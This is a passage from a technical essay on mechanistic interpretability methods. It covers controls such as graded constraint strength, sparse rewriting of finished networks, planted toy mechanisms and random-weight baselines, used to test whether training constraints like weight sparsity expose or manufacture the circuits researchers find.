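Many constraints have an adjustable strength, such as the share of weights that must be zero. Researchers can train networks at several strengths and check whether a structure remains as the strength approaches zero. Structure that the constraint exposed should remain, though it may be harder to read, while structure that the constraint manufactured should disappear.

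Suppose a structure appears in 90 per cent of runs with the constraint at full strength, 88 per cent at half strength and 87 per cent at a quarter. A straight line through these points reaches 86 per cent at zero, which suggests that the constraint exposes a structure that would form without it. If the shares were 90, 50 and 30 per cent, the line would reach 10 per cent, and most occurrences of the structure would depend on the constraint.

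The line may not stay straight. Networks may switch to another mechanism below the weakest strength tested, and the switching point can depend on other settings, as it did on width when Zhong and colleagues varied attention. The sweep should therefore include networks with no constraint. These are the matched twins, so the only additional runs needed are those at intermediate strengths.

Weakening the constraints can change the measurement as well as the network. If it makes a circuit harder to find, the detection rate falls just as it would if the circuit had disappeared. A measure that doesn't depend on readability, such as whether the network makes an error the circuit would produce, can help distinguish the two cases.

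### Removing the constraint

Another option is to train a network under the constraint, then lift the constraint and continue training, which is analogous to a genetic rescue experiment. A second copy should continue from the same checkpoint with the constraint in place, on the same data and for the same number of steps. Without this copy, researchers can't tell the effect of lifting the constraint from the effect of more training.

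If the constraint manufactured the structure, the structure may fade when the constraint is removed and training continues, whereas a structure that standard networks tend to learn anyway should remain. Persistence is less informative than fading because a manufactured structure could also last a long time. Training makes small changes and may not move the network away from a solution that already works.

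Suppose, again for illustration, that the structure would persist with probability 0.9 under exposure and 0.5 under manufacture. Starting from even odds, persistence raises the probability of exposure to only about 64 per cent, while disappearance lowers it to about 17 per cent. Selected structure may also persist, since standard networks can develop it on their own, so this control does not separate selection from exposure well.

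### Applying the constraint's form to a finished network

All these controls compare networks that learned different weights. Researchers can avoid that by rewriting a finished standard network in the form the constraint would have imposed. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, published in August, do this for weight sparsity. They approximate a weight matrix $W$ by a product of two sparse matrices, $W \approx AB$. If $h$ is the input, then

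$$hW \approx hAB = \sum_i (hA_{:,i})\,B_{i,:}.$$

Each term is a unit that reads from the few inputs where column $i$ of $A$ is nonzero and writes to the few outputs where row $i$ of $B$ is nonzero. Researchers can ablate the units one at a time. The method chooses $A$ and $B$ to minimise the average error on sample activations, with a fixed limit on the number of nonzero entries.

Like a bridge, rewriting an existing network to satisfy the constraint comes closer to measurement than training a sparse network alone, because the resulting units depend on the original weights $W$. If the constraint exposes existing structure, the rewritten network should behave like the original and contain the circuit found in the constrained network. If the constraint manufactures that structure, the rewriting should either produce large errors or be accurate but contain different circuits.

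Yan and colleagues first replaced single matrices in GPT-2 Small and several Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters. Unless they said otherwise, they compared circuits only between replacements whose losses differed by at most 0.001. At matched loss, circuits made of the new units needed fewer connections than circuits from two rival methods.

They then rewrote all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small's 12 blocks. The small errors accumulated, giving a loss of 3.90. Further training of the nonzero entries lowered the loss to 3.44. A network they trained from scratch with sparse weights and about as many nonzero entries reached 3.45. On two of four tasks, circuits from the two networks had broadly similar numbers of connections. On the other two, ablating the sparse-trained network's circuits did almost no harm or even helped, while the rewritten network's circuits passed the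 ablation test.

This weakens the claim that small circuits require sparse training. It doesn't show that sparse training finds the circuits a dense network already has, because Yan and colleagues compared the circuits' sizes, not their contents. The final adjustment also involved briefly training the network under the constraint, so the 3.44 figure doesn't describe the original network before this training. The sparse-trained network had about 68 per cent of its weights at zero, a far smaller share than in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models, and didn't use their restriction on activations.

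Yan and colleagues also included two sham factorisations. One was singular value decomposition, a standard way to factor a matrix exactly, and the other used a random orthogonal matrix for $B$ and solved for $A$. Both reproduced the original matrix perfectly, but their circuits needed more connections than the sparse version's. This difference is partly a result of how connections are counted. The GPT-2 matrix they tested has 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs, so each unit in a dense factorisation has about 3,840 connections regardless of its function. Counting units instead of connections would be a fairer test of whether sparsity finds better parts.

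The size of a circuit is also partly a property of the instrument, because it depends on how strictly one limits the nonzero entries. When Yan and colleagues lowered the limit from half the original matrix's number of entries to a quarter, the circuits had fewer connections and the replacement was slightly less accurate. The choice of error measure also matters. Factors fitted only to the weights came closer to the original matrix than factors fitted to activations (a relative error of 0.366 against 0.415 at the stricter setting), but they predicted text less well under strong sparsity.

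### Agreement between unrelated constraints

If separate streams and sparse weights both led networks to the same mechanism, that would be better evidence of exposure than either result alone. Constraints that expose what standard networks tend to learn should lead to the same mechanism, whereas a manufactured mechanism should depend on which constraint the researchers used.

This evidence is stronger the more the constraints differ. Sparse weights and sparse activations both favor using few parts, so their agreement could be as misleading as the agreement among the mesosome images.

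Before comparing the results, researchers should list what the two constraints share, including the optimiser, the dataset and the method of finding circuits. They should also decide how detailed the match must be.

Disagreement between results from different constraints can be informative even when nobody knows which result is right. If two constraints lead to incompatible mechanisms for the same behaviour, at least one result misdescribes any particular standard network, unless that network uses both mechanisms.

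### Testing predictions in standard networks

Researchers can use a constrained network to form a hypothesis with little effort, then test it on standard networks. They should write down a prediction about standard networks that other plausible mechanisms wouldn't make. The prediction should succeed if the constraint exposed a mechanism that standard networks also use. If the constraint manufactured the mechanism, the prediction should fail unless the standard network behaves that way for another reason.

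Interventions are usually better tests than observations. Researchers can use a bridge or joint ablation, but they should compare the results with those from random changes and simpler methods.

Yan and colleagues ran a small test of this kind. They used the inputs to one sparse unit to edit the original dense matrix in GPT-2, making the model favour "down" over "left" after "The opposite of up is". At the strongest setting, the edit raised the lead of "down" by 0.216 and barely changed the predictions on seven unrelated prompts. Edits of similar strength based on a random unit, or on a common fine-tuning method, had larger side effects. An edit based directly on the model's activation for that prompt did best. The test covers one prompt and shows that the dense matrix responds selectively to those inputs, but not that the model has a separate unit for opposites.

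Failed interventions are also ambiguous. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls a network overdetermined when several routes can each produce the same behaviour. Blocking one route may then change nothing, and several incompatible circuits may pass the same test. The paper recommends more targeted interventions in such cases. It treats underspecification, where several explanations fit the same data equally well, as a separate problem that calls for limits on which explanations are admissible.

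### Planted mechanisms

All these controls depend on a method for recognising the structure, which researchers can check on a network whose mechanism they built. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper with a longer version on LessWrong, does this for transcoders. A transcoder is a separate network that predicts an MLP block's output from its input through mostly inactive units. Researchers put it in place of the block and trace circuits through its units. A unit in a per-layer transcoder writes only to its own layer's output, whereas a unit in a cross-layer transcoder can also write to the outputs of later layers.

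The planted network works out whether exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true and exactly one of $c$ and $d$ is true, with 1 for true and $-1$ for false. Its first layer computes

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

If $a$ is true and $b$ is false, then $e = 1$ and $f = 0$. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, then $e$ and $f$ are both 0. The second layer computes $i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$, which is 1 only when the two inputs in each pair differ. The calculation therefore takes two steps, and cutting the connection between the layers breaks it.

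Both kinds of transcoder reproduced the network's outputs perfectly on all 16 inputs. The per-layer transcoder's second layer read the intermediate values $e$ to $h$, as the real network does. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the cross-layer transcoder used no second-layer units, and eight first-layer units acted as a lookup table. Four detected the input combinations for which the answer is true, and four detected a pair whose members were equal. A reader of this circuit would conclude that the network finds its answer in one step.

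The sparsity penalty encourages the shortcut because letting an active first-layer unit write to further layers adds less to the penalty than activating new units in those layers would. Common versions of the penalty use the combined length of everything the unit writes, so four vectors of length 1 add $\sqrt{4} = 2$ instead of 4. The researchers suggest penalizing each layer separately but had not tested this. A reader who had tried something similar on a Qwen model reported little difference in how active units were spread over the layers.

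In real language models, the evidence for this failure is indirect. On GPT-2 Small, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active units in the first layer as in later ones, while a per-layer version trained in the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, the two kinds also led to different accounts of how the model recites a software licence. The per-layer version had units for lists of present-tense verbs, and changing these units' activity made the model write "selling" instead of "sell", even in an invented licence. The cross-layer version had no such units and suggested that the model had memorised the text. The true mechanism is unknown, and the researchers accept that the cross-layer account could be right. The toy network also has so few inputs that a lookup table can be unusually small.

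Planted mechanisms can also reveal the opposite error. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders on a network that turns each number into its absolute value. The transcoders normally found the correct solution, $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. When one input made up 5 per cent of the data, a transcoder developed a unit that recognised that input and produced its output, although the network did not treat that input differently. How strongly such units formed depended on the product of the repetition and the sparsity pressure. The false unit mostly disappeared when the transcoder was trained to match how the network's output responds to small changes in its input. Olah calls the work very preliminary.

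These transcoders failed on planted mechanisms despite accurate outputs, and Korznikov and colleagues found the same problem when they tested sparse autoencoders on planted features. They made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. Three of four kinds of sparse autoencoder explained about 71 per cent of the variation but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth kind recovered 43 per cent, compared with 99.9 per cent when all the features were equally common. Testing only with equally common features can therefore overstate how well an autoencoder will recover features under more realistic conditions.

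Planting a mechanism in a standard network can test a bridge between that network and a constrained one. It can't test a constraint without a bridge, because nothing then connects the constrained network to the one containing the planted mechanism.

Researchers could also test their search method by disguising a sparse circuit as a dense one. They can do this by rotating the residual stream and adjusting the neighbouring matrices to compensate, provided the network's rescaling step doesn't depend on its axes. A search that can't find the circuit after this change would probably miss it in a matched twin.

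### Untrained networks

Some controls test a method on a case where there is known to be nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. They used a standard analysis without correcting for the number of comparisons and got apparent responses to emotion. The paper reproduces the error in a language model with random weights, finding activations that appear to track whether a film review is positive.

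Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested sparse autoencoders in this way. They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and trained autoencoders on several versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model at the start of training
- models with new random weights of the same average and spread as the trained ones, with or without the original token vectors
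- the trained model with fresh noise in place of each token's vector, so that the same word never looked the same twice

A language model scored readability by describing what activated each of 100 units and then trying to recognise examples from the description. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the random networks scored about as well as the trained one, so a high score doesn't show that a unit reflects something the network learned. The test could still detect a complete lack of structure, since the version with noisy tokens scored near chance.

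Heap and colleagues did separate the trained and random networks with another measure, how widely each unit's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained model, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if later units respond to more abstract properties. In the random networks it usually stayed low, because many units responded to only one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has a sparse structure and that random layers preserve or even strengthen it, but their toy experiments don't establish which happens in transformers.

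The same control works for architectural constraints. Researchers can search a constrained network before training it, and anything they find there comes from the design, the data or the search method. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists less drastic versions, including resetting one block, randomly rotating the activations and using partly trained networks. Resetting one block can show whether a structure depends on what that block learned.

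Comparison with random weights is a weak test because it shows only that training contributed to the structure. A structure that training produces only under the constraint would also pass. For circuits in trained networks, a nonsense task like the one in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori's replication of Gao and colleagues, is a harder test because it keeps the trained weights but replaces the real behaviour with a meaningless one.

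### A worked combination of controls

*Beyond Depth Truncation* (Dau, Khuat and Nguyen, September 2026) combines several of these controls to study language models that apply the same layers repeatedly. To test whether such a model uses its depth, researchers usually stop it early and measure how much worse it predicts. But stopping early changes several things at once: the model applies fewer blocks, it performs fewer distinct iterations, and its final output step receives activations unlike those it received in training.

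Their main model, Sona, has 542.8 million parameters and applies two reasoning blocks four times each. Stopping after one application instead of eight raised the loss from 1.217 to 2.643 nats. They used three positive controls to find out why:

- Repeating the first iteration until the model had made all eight applications gave a loss of 1.960. Using four distinct iterations of the first block before repeating gave 1.999, so the extra iterations didn't help.
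- Running the last few applications instead of the first few showed that their number wasn't all that mattered. The last two gave a lower loss than the last four.
- Correcting the model's confidence at each depth reduced the gap between one and eight applications by about 26 per cent.

Dau and colleagues conclude that nearly half of the apparent effect of depth "is not depth". They attribute 48 per cent of the original gap to the number of applications, about $-3$ per cent to distinct iterations and 55 per cent to using both blocks in order. The confidence effect overlaps with these shares.

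That label is questionable because each application works on the output of the previous one, so repeating an iteration eight times is still eight steps of computation. Iterations within a block share their weights, and as Dau and colleagues describe it, the control mainly changes whether each iteration gets its own marker. It shows that the markers matter little, but not that repeated computation is useless.

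The negative control applied the same changes to two ordinary transformers. Repeating a layer made these models worse, so the share due to the number of applications was negative. This shows that the protocol doesn't always produce a positive share. The share due to confidence stayed positive, at 3.3 and 14.5 per cent on mathematical text and 16.5 and 28.9 per cent on general text. Cutting layers from an ordinary transformer therefore causes some of the same problem, although the paper concludes that it "produces no such confounding artifact".

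The training intervention is the strongest part of the study. Sona had always trained at a depth of eight, and Dau and colleagues suspected that this had fitted its output step to that depth. They trained two branches from the same checkpoint for another 1,000 steps, a control at depth eight and one at randomly varied depths. The share of the gap due to confidence fell from 29.9 per cent to 5.1 per cent with varied depths but only to 27.3 per cent in the control, so extra training alone can't explain the change.

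An earlier attempt failed because it varied the iterations within each block but always ran both blocks, so the network never trained at the shallow settings used in the test. The share rose to 34.0 per cent. Lifting a restriction shows little if training still leaves out the conditions being tested. The successful version used one seed and made the model somewhat worse at full depth, raising its loss from 1.442 to 1.580.

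Finally, Dau and colleagues trained three networks to check the protocol. One always used eight applications, one used one to eight, and one used five to eight. The researchers predicted in advance that, when tested at shallow depths, the first and third networks would have a share above 5 per cent and the second would not. After 6,000 steps, the shares were 23.5, $-3.7$ and 11.8 per cent respectively, as predicted.

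The third network makes this a demanding test because it had trained at varied depths. Its high share supports the more specific claim that the output step works poorly at depths it has never seen. But the researchers controlled only the training schedule and relied on their own theory to predict its effect. The result also depended on how long the networks trained. After 1,500 steps, all three shares were below 5 per cent, and the same threshold would have flagged none of them.

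Measuring one network also isn't enough. The share due to distinct iterations changed from $-2.8$ to $+0.5$ per cent when the measurements were repeated on another checkpoint, although the confidence intervals were only 0.8 and 0.2 points wide. Those intervals covered variation between test documents, not between networks.

### Choosing controls on a limited budget

The controls make different predictions and fail in different ways:

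| Control | If the constraint exposed the structure | If it manufactured the structure | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched twins | Nearly all twins have it | Almost no twins have it | The search misses it in standard networks |
| Sham constraint | It usually appears under the sham too | It needs the real constraint's content, or lost capacity alone produces it | The sham is too harsh or contains real content |
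| Graded strength | It remains as strength approaches zero | It fades | Networks switch mechanism below the weakest setting |
| Removal and further training | It persists | It may fade | Training stays near its starting solution |
| Same form applied to a finished network | The rewriting is accurate and contains the same circuit | The rewriting is inaccurate or contains other circuits | Adjustments after rewriting change the network |
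| Unrelated constraints | They agree | They disagree | The constraints share a bias |
| Predictions in standard networks | They succeed | They usually fail | Another mechanism makes the same prediction |
| Planted mechanism | The search finds it | The search finds it | The planted case is too easy |
| Untrained network | The search finds nothing | The search finds nothing, unless the design alone creates the structure | Passing says little about standard networks |

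The last two rows test the search method, so they barely distinguish the hypotheses themselves. They belong early in the work because they are cheap and the other results depend on them. A reasonable order would be:

1. Write down the structure, the level of detail at which networks must match and the result that would count against exposure.
2. Run the search on untrained networks and on a planted or disguised mechanism. If it fails, improve it before training anything else.
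3. Test the most distinctive prediction in a standard network that already exists. This needs no training and can rule out a bad hypothesis quickly.
4. Train matched twins, at a small size if necessary. When the structure is already known to be common under the constraint, most new runs should be standard ones, because their share is the uncertain quantity.
5. If the twins seem to lack the structure, try joint ablation and rewrite one of them in the constrained form before concluding that it is absent.
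6. Add a sham or intermediate strengths if the claim is about which part of the constraint matters.
7. Leave removal and unrelated constraints until last. Removal often gives an ambiguous answer, and a second constraint can require as much work as the first.

For example, a researcher with enough computing power for 20 small runs might train 5 constrained networks, 10 standard ones and 5 with a sham constraint. If the structure appeared in all 5 constrained networks and none of the standard ones, exposure would be very unlikely, provided the search had found a disguised copy in step 2. If it appeared in 4 of the 10 standard networks, selection would be the best explanation, and the researcher should use the next runs to examine what the other 6 had learned instead.
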